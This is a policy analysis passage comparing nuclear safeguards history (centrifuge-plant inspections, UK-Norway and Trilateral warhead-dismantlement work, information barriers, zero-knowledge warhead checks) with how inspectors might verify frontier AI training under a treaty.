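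Chip counting is therefore a counterpart of material accountancy only when the treaty limits how many chips a state may have, or requires them to stay switched off or in a particular place. If the treaty limits what the chips may compute, inspectors also need checks such as replay, which bring them closer to the training itself. Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty at enrichment plants, where the machines are secret and even an inspector who has only come to weigh uranium cylinders may have to work close to them.

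## Gas centrifuge plants: inspecting a secret machine

A gas centrifuge is a sealed cylinder, one to three metres tall, with a rotor inside that spins very fast. The operator feeds it uranium hexafluoride, a uranium compound that becomes a gas when warmed. The spinning pushes molecules containing the heavier uranium-238 slightly harder towards the wall, so the gas near the middle becomes a little richer in uranium-235. Separate pipes carry away the richer and poorer gas.

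A single machine enriches uranium only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a series of stages called a cascade. Each stage passes its richer gas to the next stage and its poorer gas back to the one before. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014) models a cascade of 164 machines like those at Iran's Natanz plant. Natural uranium enters at about 0.7% uranium-235, and six stages raise it to 0.94%, 1.22%, 1.60%, 2.08%, 2.70% and finally 3.5%, which is enough for a power reactor.

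Weapon-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. The same machines can produce it if the operator joins cascades end to end or feeds the product back in. Most of the separative work, the industry's standard measure of enrichment effort, comes early. Uranium at 3.5% has already received 63% of the work needed to reach 90%, and uranium at 19.75% has received 91%. Boyer estimates that Natanz, with about 8,900 machines, could have turned its stock of 3.5% uranium into enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in 117 days.

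Commercial plants are much bigger. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, take 3,000 tonnes of separative work a year as a typical capacity for the smaller of the large new plants, more than 300 times Natanz's capacity. Scaling up the Natanz estimate suggests that such a plant would need about eight hours using every machine, or three and a half days using a tenth of them, plus the time to rearrange the pipes.

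Inspectors therefore want to see how the pipes connect the machines, but the owners want to keep the machines hidden. The most secret parts are inside the casing: the rotor, its bearings and the scoops that draw off the gas. In *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009) stress in capital letters that the IAEA does not need to check these parts. But a visitor with the right training might learn something useful from the size of the casings, the layout of the pipes and the readings on the instruments. Durst and colleagues advise designers to conceal any display that could reveal how the process runs.

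Keeping inspectors out of the hall would protect all of this. They could still weigh and sample cylinders of uranium elsewhere in the plant, but an operator could fill an unrecorded cylinder inside the hall. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA official says that inspectors who stay outside cannot give any assurance that the plant isn't enriching uranium to higher levels.

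### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together. Their joint company, Urenco, built plants at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands. Enrichment plants were only beginning to come under IAEA inspection, and the agency acknowledged that it had no experience of safeguarding them. When inspectors asked to enter the plant at Almelo, the former official recalls, "They say you cannot enter. All hell breaks loose."

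According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), disagreements over access and other basic questions delayed a common approach for more than a decade. West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about whether safeguards should cover undeclared activities. If inspectors only had to account for declared uranium, they would have much less reason to enter the hall.

In November 1980 the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with two inspectorates, the IAEA and Euratom, which inspects civilian nuclear material in the European Community (Menzel, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*). All six governments already had centrifuge technology, so the participants could discuss it with little risk of spreading it to new states. Countries without the technology did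 not take part, though their nationals might later serve as inspectors.

The three Urenco partners had great difficulty agreeing on a joint position. Walker reports that by late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch government would settle the inspection terms for Almelo on its own, against their wishes. He accepts that the partnership may have slowed an agreement on that plant. But he thinks the better argument is that three countries sharing one enrichment programme, together with the access rule they eventually accepted, did more to limit proliferation than a quicker deal without the partners would have.

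### Who should carry the instrument?

The project considered both keeping inspectors out of the hall and giving them various degrees of access. The American contribution on access was Gordon, Stewart and colleagues' *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (1981), which used a plant then under construction at Portsmouth, Ohio. The simplest approach was for inspectors to install their own radiation monitors or carry them round, but because this raised secrecy concerns, Gordon and colleagues also looked at ways for plant staff to do some of the work.

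| Type of monitor | Who installs or carries it | Who maintains it | Experience by 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Inspectors, or staff under their supervision | Inspectors | Similar to sealed cameras at spent-fuel pools |
| Fixed | Inspectors, or staff under their supervision | Staff, by swapping sealed parts | None by an inspectorate |
| Fixed | Staff | Staff, by swapping sealed parts | None by anyone |
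| Portable | Inspectors | Inspectors | Normal practice at fuel factories |
| Portable | Staff, while the inspector waits outside | The inspectorate supplies it sealed | The hardest technically, and perhaps impracticable |

The last option would protect the most secrets and allow inspections with hardly any notice, since the staff wouldn't need to hide anything from an inspector waiting outside. But a dishonest operator could hold even a sealed instrument against the wrong pipe, so the inspector would need proof of where it was and how the staff were using it.

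The possible instruments, locations and purposes could be combined in 290 ways. Gordon and colleagues judged 84 practical and chose ten of these for closer study, but warned that nobody had yet established whether any would work. They found that secrecy required different degrees of access only when inspectors used radiation monitors. Inspectors still had to go inside to check the layout of the machines by eye.

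After two and a half years, the project's participants settled on occasional surprise visits to the hall combined with regular inspections outside it. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, a technical paper on measurements inside the hall, reports that they reached this conclusion in early 1983 and wanted the same approach to apply to every country with the technology. If only one company had to admit inspectors, it would be taking a commercial risk that its competitors avoided.

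### Limited-frequency unannounced access

The resulting rule is called limited-frequency unannounced access. Durst and colleagues say inspectors typically enter the cascade hall 4 to 14 times a year. Boyer gives 4 to 12 visits a year for plants with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. Both give two hours as the time between the IAEA's request and entry. That gives the operator enough time to cover a display, but should be too short to put rearranged pipes back. Some countries do not allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, which makes the timing easier to predict.

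Neither source gives a standard route for inspectors. They must be able to walk the hall from end to end and follow the pipes, which Durst and colleagues recommend colour-coding to make them easier to follow. The IAEA, the state and the operator negotiate the details for each plant, including how to protect its secrets.

Inside the hall, inspectors look for unreported equipment that could feed uranium in or draw it off, and for cascades that someone has joined in series. They compare what they see with albums of reference photographs. The albums contain sensitive information, so they stay at the plant in an enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities. Inspectors also measure radiation from the pipes and wipe surfaces to collect traces of uranium. The IAEA's criteria allow them to take gas samples from the hall, but operators seldom permit it. Video surveillance in the hall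 is generally forbidden.

The project recommended a "go/no-go" technique for the radiation measurement. The inspector learns whether the enrichment is acceptable but not its exact value, which makes this an early black-box tool. It works because an inspector can tell from the gas in a pipe whether the plant is making weapon-grade uranium without learning how the centrifuges work.

Surprise visits are less likely to catch an operator in the act than they may sound. Suppose *n* visits fall on random days of the year and an operator makes weapon-grade uranium for *d* days. The chance that at least one visit falls in that period is

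P = 1 − (1 − *d*/365)^*n*

With 12 visits, this gives a 64% chance for a 30-day operation but only 12% for a four-day one. With four visits, the chances are 29% and 4%. Much of the deterrent at a large plant must therefore come from the traces an operator leaves behind. Inspectors can wipe surfaces to find tiny particles of highly enriched uranium, which can remain long after the pipes are back in place.

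### What the rule missed

The 1983 approach was meant to catch weapon-grade enrichment and the theft of declared uranium. It did not deal with undeclared feed, as Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues explain in *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6* (2009). An operator could bring in uranium the IAEA had never seen, enrich it to the normal level for reactor fuel and send it to a small secret plant, which would have only about a third of the work left to do to reach weapon grade. The pipes in the hall would all be in the right place, and the go/no-go measurement would show nothing wrong.

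The IAEA later responded with short-notice random inspections and "mailbox" declarations. The operator reports movements of uranium cylinders to an electronic mailbox without knowing when inspectors will next arrive, and the inspectors compare the reports with what they find. A trial at Urenco's plant in Gronau, Germany, showed this was feasible. By 2012, detecting undeclared feed was one of three standard objectives at centrifuge plants, according to *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* by Laughter, McCowan and colleagues.

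As commercial plants grew, missing uranium also became harder to detect from their accounts. At a plant with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes, even very accurate measurements leave a standard error of about 76 kg of uranium-235 in the yearly accounts, which is roughly the IAEA's 75 kg benchmark for low-enriched uranium. The alarm threshold is three times the standard error, or about 230 kg, and a loss of that size would have only an even chance of setting off the alarm.

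Better instruments could help with both problems. Inspectors already had a portable monitor that they could place on a pipe to check the enrichment. A fixed version sends periodic messages to the IAEA, but it had seen little use by 2009. Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues calculated that a more accurate monitor, combined with the operator's scales and a system for tracking cylinders, could cut the samples sent for laboratory analysis at their example plant from 109 a year to 15.

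However, a better instrument can also reveal more. If a meter recorded the flow of gas as well as its enrichment, someone who knew the number of centrifuges could work out how well each one performed. In Boyer's model of Natanz, which uses figures from IAEA reports to its Board, each machine does about one unit of separative work a year. A competitor would like to know this number for a modern Urenco machine, though a newcomer could not learn from it how to build one.

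### Selling the machine without the knowledge

When a country buys an enrichment plant, its staff are also outsiders who come near the centrifuges, and they are there every day. Suppliers can limit what the buyer learns by providing working centrifuges but keeping the designs and manufacturing methods secret, an arrangement called black-box supply.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, includes this practice in its guidelines. The 2013 version, reprinted in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013), covers enrichment technologies that had worked on a significant scale by the end of 2008. Suppliers should avoid, as far as practicable, transferring the technology to design and make the equipment. They should also ask buyers to accept the equipment "under conditions that do not permit or enable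 replication of the facilities". Suppliers may share the information needed for regulation and for safe installation and operation, without revealing the design and manufacturing technology.

For example, Urenco's plant at Eunice, New Mexico, uses the company's European centrifuges, and the United States accepted the plant without receiving the technology to make them. The United States had developed centrifuges of its own, so the arrangement mattered more as a precedent for other countries than as a way to keep the United States from learning to enrich uranium.

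Black-box supply makes a plant harder to copy, but does not stop its owner from misusing it. Under the guidelines, suppliers should therefore seek a binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium above 20%, and design it to make higher enrichment as difficult as possible. Inspectors must still check that the buyer keeps the promise. The buyer's staff will also learn how to run the plant, including how to handle the gas and keep the cascades working.

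### How centrifuge knowledge spread

The best-known leak of centrifuge technology came from an employee. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO, a contractor for Urenco's Dutch partner, in 1972. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo helping translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of companies that supplied parts, and went on to lead the country's main enrichment project. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Boyer notes that, before this, only certain nuclear-weapon states and some stable states without nuclear weapons had the technology.

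Khan was never an inspector, and he had left the Netherlands almost five years before the Hexapartite project began. The six governments spent two and a half years deciding how much of the centrifuge technology inspectors could see. Drawings of it had already reached Pakistan, but the governments still had reason to be careful because Urenco's newer machines were much better than the ones Khan knew about.

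An inspector who made 14 visits a year over a seven-year IAEA career would enter a cascade hall 98 times, always with an escort and without seeing a rotor. Khan worked for FDO for more than three years, read the design documents and had the training to understand them. Even so, Pakistan needed imported parts and years of development before it could make weapon-grade uranium.

Inspectors may have leaked little because the rule limited what they could see, so their record doesn't show that free access would have been safe. Khan's case is better evidence of where the larger risk lay, which was with people who handled the secrets as part of their job, including those who worked for a contractor.

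### Laboratory staff and inspectors in AI

Employees of frontier AI laboratories see unpublished methods daily, and many of them move between companies. A state that wants those methods can offer an engineer a job, or recruit from the contractors that prepare training data or build reinforcement-learning environments. An AI treaty that strictly limited inspectors but ignored these people would leave the easier route open.

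This affects how much a state gains by sending an inspector. If it can already hire experienced engineers from the leading laboratories, a few weeks of escorted visits add little. If laboratories start vetting their staff as weapons laboratories do, and stop hiring from some countries, those countries gain more from sending an inspector.

A company that guards its technology can still help train inspectors. In 2024 Urenco announced plans for a centre at Capenhurst to help train IAEA inspectors and develop safeguards equipment. Urenco presumably expects to teach them to inspect a centrifuge plant without revealing how to make a centrifuge. A frontier AI laboratory could offer a similar course on chips, cables and training records, as long as someone independent checked that it wasn't teaching inspectors to overlook things.

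The centrifuge rule would carry over best to inspectors who check the cables between groups of chips, since they can tell from the cables, as from the pipes in a cascade hall, whether the machines are connected in a forbidden way. Reading the training code to investigate a failed replay is like opening a centrifuge's casing and taking out the rotor. An analyst who does this needs access closer to what Khan had as a translator than to what an inspector gets in a cascade hall. I would therefore vet these analysts and restrict their later employment in the same way as for laboratory staff with access to the code, even if the treaty calls them inspectors.

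## Warhead dismantlement: inspectors from states without nuclear weapons

The NPT lets non-nuclear-weapon states enrich uranium under inspection, but Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping them get a bomb, and Article II forbids them from accepting such help. If a Norwegian inspector learned a British weapon design while checking that Britain had dismantled the weapon, both countries could be in breach.

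Warhead dismantlement is the closest precedent for an AI treaty whose members inspect work that the treaty is meant to keep most of them from learning to do. Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty require both the host and the inspectors to keep weapon designs secret, whereas a host can choose whether to ask the IAEA for managed access.

But under Article VI, the members also promise to negotiate nuclear disarmament, and states without weapons want evidence that it is happening. Heireng and Enger (2010) write in *The role of non-nuclear weapons states in a disarmament regime* that the weapon states had until then mostly verified dismantlement themselves. They argue that this gives everyone else too little assurance.

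### What inspectors noticed in 1967

The United States tried to measure the problem a year before the NPT opened for signature. In Field Test 34, American military officers stood in for Soviet inspectors at four weapons plants. They examined 72 objects: 40 real nuclear weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes. The inspectors had to say which were real and write down any classified information they noticed, which the plants made no attempt to hide. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) gives the results from the declassified final report.

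| Access level | What inspectors could do with each object | Classified items exposed in the whole test | Correct calls, real or fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look at the outside, measure and weigh it | 34 | 48% |
| 2 | Also look in through open access doors and use a Geiger counter | 41 | 68% |
| 3 | Also take photographs and identify the radioactive materials | 60 | 75% |
| 4 | Also study X-ray plates | 112 | 80% |

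Inspectors with the least access did no better than a team that called every object real, which would have scored 56%. Moving from the first level of access to the second exposed 7 more secrets and raised the score by 20 percentage points. Adding the X-ray plates exposed 52 more secrets but raised the score by only 5 points. In this test, at least, inspectors gained most of their ability to tell real weapons from fakes before the last step in access, which revealed the most about the weapons' design.

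The inspectors noticed only 56% of the classified items they were exposed to, which the final report attributed to their limited training and experience. They noticed more at the higher access levels if they had already inspected at the lower ones, as the idea of absorptive capacity would predict. This means practice can make inspectors better at learning secrets as well as at detecting cheating. These inspectors had also taken a refresher course on weapon design. Inspectors from a country with no weapons programme would probably have recognised less, though they could have taken their photographs home to someone with more expertise.

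Another part of the test shows why inspectors distrust a host's equipment. Plant staff made 187 attempts to deceive inspectors about the composition of uranium and plutonium samples, for instance by remotely changing an instrument's reading. The inspectors caught seven, mostly because equipment malfunctioned or laboratory staff made mistakes. Three professional scientists from one of the plants, who did nearly all the measuring themselves, missed all 12 attempts to deceive them.

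### Swapping roles in Norway

Britain and Norway began studying the problem together in 2007. Their first full account, *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010), describes the work as the first such research by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) worked with four Norwegian laboratories. VERTIC, the London organisation that published Cliff and colleagues' history, acted as independent observer.

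For the exercises of 2008 and 2009, the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the hosts from "Torland", a nuclear-weapon state that had promised to dismantle its ten "Odin" bombs. British experts played inspectors from "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. The swap removed the main danger, that a host would reveal a secret weapon design, because the Norwegians had never seen one. The exercises took place at a Norwegian nuclear site, and the mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope widely used in industry and medicine, instead of plutonium. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, the substitute allowed the two teams to discuss all the technical problems freely.

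In December 2008 the inspectors toured the site and negotiated what they would be allowed to do. They asked to take a radiation reading of the bomb outside its container, arguing that this would tie the reading to the bomb. The hosts refused, suspecting that the inspectors wanted a longer look at the casing. Cliff and colleagues report that the inspectors admitted this was part of the reason.

The inspectors returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantlement of one bomb. They gave up their phones and watches, notionally changed into clothes supplied by the hosts, and walked through a metal detector. Escorts went with them, and covers hid sensitive equipment. The hosts issued numbered notepads and read the notes before releasing them. Host staff took the measurements and applied the seals while the inspectors watched.

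The inspectors relied on a chain of custody, an unbroken record showing that what left each room was what had gone in, because they never saw anyone take the bomb apart. First they swept the empty room with radiation detectors to check for hidden nuclear material, and sealed it against secret removals. The hosts then brought in the sealed container and worked behind closed doors. Afterwards an instrument confirmed that the container declared to hold the bomb's core gave off the agreed radiation, and ordinary detectors confirmed that the other containers held nothing radioactive. The inspectors marked each seal with glitter set in glue, whose random pattern is very hard to copy. They photographed the pattern and later flicked between old and new pictures to see whether anything had moved.

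Some of this went badly. Seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The covers over the dismantling tools could have hidden stolen material. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts also realised that individually harmless answers might together reveal something sensitive.

The inspectors still reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. But they could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. Specialists call this the initialisation problem. If the hosts had put a dummy in the first container, the inspectors would have tracked the dummy through the same process.

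Unlike the plants in 1967, the hosts in these exercises did not try to cheat, so the inspectors' confidence went largely untested. The hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, but the secrets were not real, and the inspectors came from a country that already knew how to build a bomb. The hosts' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the same procedures would protect a real design from someone who wanted it.

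### Seventy-five minutes in Britain

In December 2010 the two countries took the roles they would have in a real inspection. AWE set up a mock storage building in a low-security part of one of its sites, and Norwegian experts inspected it, including some former inspectors for the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* reports that the planners deliberately made the exercise harder by telling the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help.

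The Norwegians had expected a full briefing, floor plans and permission to confirm the site's location by satellite navigation. The hosts refused to release plans or let the inspectors confirm the location. They would not describe the transport vehicles or say how the bomb's container was made, since the container was part of the bomb's physical protection. They were also nervous about letting anyone measure background radiation, because the readings might reveal what went on in the building.

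Each visit was limited to four inspectors and 75 minutes. The hosts cited safety rules on explosives and radiation, but they also wanted short visits because these were easier to control. The inspectors thought the time limit applied only to the room with the container, but the hosts counted all time in the building, including changing into protective clothing, which used up much of the visit. Inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways, away from the container and the walls. The hosts issued notepads at the entrance, collected them at the exit and gave the inspectors photocopies of the pages that security staff had cleared.

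Because the hosts supplied and operated all the equipment, the inspectors asked for a way to check the seals. They picked two sets at random from a batch. They took one set away and cut it open to look for tampering. The hosts carried the other set in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in view until someone used the seals, but both sides lost sight of them at times. Host staff then put the seals on the container, and one inspector could step forward to check them.

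The Norwegians completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. They knew roughly what happened in the building, but could not identify the routes someone might use to remove nuclear material or explain how the work there fitted into the whole process. Managed access had hidden some information that inspectors should not know, but also some that they needed to plan an inspection.

The initiative concluded that a helpful host makes inspections more convincing. That is probably right, but inspectors can also mistake friendliness for evidence. In 2009, relations grew warmer over the week. Later research with King's College London therefore distinguished trust (a belief about the other side's intentions) from confidence (a judgement based on evidence). The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2015) argues that a good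 system must produce confidence whether or not the two sides trust each other.

### A red light or a green one

In 2009, inspectors checked the containers with an information barrier, an instrument Britain and Norway had designed together. It measures something secret but shows the inspector only what both sides have agreed to reveal.

Radioactive isotopes give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector that sorts the rays by energy can show what an object contains. In 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists take such a reading of a warhead on the cruiser *Slava*. The full reading showed plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and indicated that some of the uranium had once been in a reactor. Cliff and colleagues report that most analysts think this single reading revealed no design secrets. Several readings from different distances might have revealed how far apart the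 main parts were.

The British-Norwegian barrier has a germanium detector connected to a battery-powered electronic unit. The unit records the energies of the gamma rays, and its software compares them with those the declared material should produce. A green light means the material is present, and a red light means there is too little of it or none. The unit then deletes the data.

The first version looked for cobalt-60. By 2015 the team had a version for plutonium, which works out

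*R* = amount of plutonium-239 / amount of plutonium-240

and shows green if *R* is above an agreed threshold. Plutonium for weapons has a high ratio, while plutonium from the used fuel of a power reactor usually has a much lower one. A state may want to keep the exact ratio in its warheads secret, but both sides can know the threshold.

Inspectors can learn much more from many coloured lights than from one. If they could reset the threshold, each reading could halve the range in which the true ratio might lie, and ten readings would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. So nobody should be able to change the threshold during an inspection. Even a fixed threshold can leak information if the true ratio is close to it. Suppose random error makes the same warhead show red in 16% of repeated readings. An inspector who knows the typical size of that error, and that it follows a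 bell curve, can work out that the true ratio is about one standard error above the threshold. The host therefore wants a threshold far below the true ratio, whereas the inspectors want one high enough to exclude reactor plutonium.

The team tested the barrier in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland, on plutonium samples of several hundred grams, with Euratom inspectors present. They improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. It was still a research tool, and the UK-Norway Initiative warned that using it in a real inspection would be difficult. A green light also doesn't prove that the container holds a warhead, because a host with spare weapon-grade plutonium could put a lump of it in the container and keep the warhead.

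### Certifying and authenticating the barrier

The host has to certify the barrier, checking that it leaks no secrets, and the inspectors have to authenticate it, checking that nobody has rigged it to show green. These checks conflict. The host wants to be the last to handle the barrier before it goes near a warhead, in case the inspectors have added a transmitter, but then the inspectors cannot be sure that it still works as agreed. After the measurement, the host won't let them take the whole device away, because some trace of the secret reading might remain in its memory.

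Random selection is one way to guard against tampering. Suppose the host makes ten identical barriers. The inspectors choose one at random to use and five others to take apart, and taking a barrier apart always reveals any tampering. If the host has rigged one barrier, the inspectors have a 10% chance of using it and a 50% chance of finding it. If the host has rigged three, the chance that the inspectors use a rigged barrier without finding another falls to 5%, and the chance that they find at least one rises to 92%. A dishonest host therefore does best by rigging only one. Making more barriers lowers its chance of success, which is 2% with 50 barriers.

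These figures assume that nobody can alter the chosen barrier before the measurement. In the 2010 exercise, the inspectors lost sight of the seals after choosing them and before anyone used them, a problem that better sampling would not have solved.

Britain and Norway also tried to make their barrier easy to check by building it from ordinary commercial components in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one it had removed. Afterwards they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. To compare how hard each version was to authenticate, the team wrote the software in both Ada, a high-level programming language, and assembly code, which is close to the machine's own instructions. Assembly code avoids the need to trust a compiler, the program that translates a language like Ada for the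 machine, but it takes much longer to read. In the 2009 exercise, however, the players only pretended to certify and authenticate the equipment.

Helping to build the barrier let Norway trust it without knowing the weapon, because designing the barrier requires no secret information. It takes knowledge of electronics, software and the gamma rays that plutonium emits, all of which Norwegian scientists could lawfully study. They helped write the specification, build the prototypes and decide what counted as a pass. Both countries could check the light using samples of known composition. The detector measures something secret only when the host puts a real warhead in front of it, after the Norwegians have done their part of the design. The UK-Norway Initiative states that the partners neither discussed nor used any proliferation-sensitive information at any point.

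Norway might have trusted the device less if Britain had built it alone. Before the joint work began, Norwegian reviewers had warned that states without nuclear weapons might reject the results of even an information barrier that worked, because almost everyone who had discussed the technology worked for a state with nuclear weapons. But joint construction only convinces states that have people able to take part. A country without specialists in radiation measurement would still have to rely on Norway's judgment or train its own.

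### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA had worked on a similar device from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons permanently, so that neither country could use it in weapons again. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the agency's normal safeguards did not suit this task. Inspectors usually measure nuclear material as exactly as they can, but this material could still be in a secret form, such as a bomb's core. The participants concluded that every method the IAEA used could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. The IAEA's inspectors come from many countries, so showing them the data would have caused the same legal problem as showing it to Norway.

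Their information barrier checked three agreed properties of a sealed container:

- It contained plutonium.
- The plutonium had no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239.
- The mass was above a minimum agreed for each storage site.

The minimum mass made this a stricter test than the British-Norwegian one. The barrier estimated the mass by combining gamma-ray readings with a neutron count. The participants also discussed checking only a sample of the containers, and took the loss of about 1% of the stock as the smallest change that mattered. The sampling calculation is the same for replaying segments of a training run.

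They considered having the IAEA build the equipment, but the two governments might then have needed 18 months to review it. They preferred to have the governments make several copies of the equipment and let the agency take one away to examine while the others stayed under seal.

The participants avoided the initialisation problem by agreeing that the IAEA would accept plutonium in classified forms without establishing that it had come from warheads. This was enough to keep the plutonium out of future weapons, but it could not show that anyone had dismantled a particular bomb.

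By the end they had demonstrated a prototype and reported that there were no technical obstacles. The initiative ended for other reasons. The United States wanted to submit whole bomb cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not get it. New governments in both countries also had other priorities. Rockwood and Shea later proposed building on the work so that the agency could verify material from any state with nuclear weapons, in *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament*.

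### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier that checks a few properties can pass any object that has them. A stricter test compares the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead known to be real. But the template is also secret, so someone has to guard it, and the comparison again depends on electronics that both sides have to trust. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspections more complex and are hard to certify and authenticate. They looked for a measurement that would never record the secret.

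Their idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Glaser and Goldston (2015) set out the steps for warheads in a presentation:

1. The host provides a reference warhead, which both sides accept as genuine, and the warhead to be tested.
2. In private, the host loads two identical sets of detectors with the "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image. The detectors hold tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the host can create some bubbles in advance.
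3. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which warhead.
4. A machine sends neutrons through each warhead into the detectors behind it, which adds more bubbles.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles.

Suppose the reference warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through to one detector and each leaves a bubble. The host loads that detector with 3,800 bubbles, for a total of 5,000. Where the warhead is thicker and lets only 400 through, the host loads 4,600. Every detector ends at about 5,000, so the inspector sees a uniform picture that doesn't reveal the warhead's shape. If a fake lets 1,500 neutrons through at the first spot, that detector ends at 5,300. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is about √5,000, or 71, so an excess of 300 is more than four times what chance would typically produce.

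The random variation could itself reveal something about the warhead, because a count of 1,200 neutrons varies more than a count of 400. The host can prevent this by making the preloaded number vary randomly in the same way as neutron counts do. The total then has the same average and spread however many neutrons pass through the warhead.

A dishonest host could load one set of detectors to suit the real warhead and the other to suit a fake. But the inspector chooses which set goes behind which object, so there is a 50% chance that they are mismatched and neither picture is uniform. After *n* rounds, the chance of catching the host is 1 − (1/2)^*n*, or about 97% after five.

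The inspector needs to understand neutrons and probability, but not bomb design. The method works best when the host is honest and careful. If the host loads the detectors incorrectly or puts a genuine warhead slightly out of position, the image will be uneven and may show part of the warhead's outline. The preloaded detectors must also stay secret until the test is over, because anyone who counted the bubbles beforehand could work out the image.

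In computer simulations for the version in *Nature*, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston found that the test could detect the removal of material from a warhead without revealing anything about a genuine one. Philippe and colleagues then ran a physical experiment, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used neutrons and bubble detectors to confirm that two arrangements of metal cubes were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The experiment supports the physics, but nobody has shown that the method works in a weapons plant, with real warheads and a host under time pressure.

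### Finding a genuine reference warhead

Comparing items with a reference warhead is useless if the reference is a fake. A host could supply a dummy as the reference and identical dummies for the tests. Every test would then pass, but the inspectors would have evidence only that the items were the same.

One solution is to take the reference from a missile on active duty. A state that relies on its missiles to deter attack takes a military risk if it arms them with dummies. If it did so on one missile in 20 anyway, inspectors who chose three missiles at random would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting three dummies. If they got a mixture, comparing the warheads would show that they differ. The inspectors must keep the chosen warheads in sight all the way from the missile base to the test site.

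This is harder for bombs in storage, like the fictional Odins. In 2009 the hosts offered documents with serial numbers, dates and signatures, and let a few inspectors see the outside of the bomb. The UK-Norway Initiative thought such records had limited value without measurements to support them. A 1997 American government study had also found that inspectors could not determine a warhead's type only from what they saw at the dismantlement plants, and would need information from elsewhere, such as the military's storage depots.

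Solving the problem may therefore mean sending inspectors to missile bases and depots, where they would see different secrets. They might learn where a country keeps its warheads and how it guards them, which could help an enemy plan an attack. The UK-Norway Initiative concluded that states without nuclear weapons should be able to help maintain the chain of custody, but left open what part they could play in confirming that the object at the start of the chain was a warhead.

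### Practising on substitutes

Cobalt and mock buildings have also been useful for teaching. From 2013 to 2015, Britain, Norway and King's College London ran six exercises for students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The students attended lectures and then took part in a simulated inspection. The UK-Norway Initiative also suggests that states without nuclear weapons ask staff at their own explosives and nuclear plants what restrictions to expect, since many would be similar in a weapons plant.

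Training inspectors to verify warhead dismantlement spreads little weapons capability because checking seals, sweeping rooms and negotiating access are different skills from designing a bomb. Inspectors who count AI chips or check cables could train in the same way, though analysts who practise replays would learn skills closer to those needed to train AI.

More countries joined this work through the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, set up in 2014. It involved more than 25 countries in its first three years. In June 2017 its members spent a day talking through how a multinational team could follow a warhead from temporary storage, through dismantlement, to the storage of its parts. Dunn (2017), in *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, reports that they thought multilateral monitoring should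 be possible despite "tough challenges". They considered information barriers essential but not yet ready for use. They expected plutonium to be easier to confirm than uranium, and high explosive to be harder than either.

The participants agreed that some uncertainty would always remain, because inspectors could not watch the dismantlement itself. They hoped that many imperfect checks would make up for each other's weaknesses. They had assumed that the host complied fully with the agreement, so they did not test how well the checks would catch cheating. Germany and France later organised practical exercises for the partnership at Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022, in which international teams inspected a simulated dismantlement, again without a real warhead.

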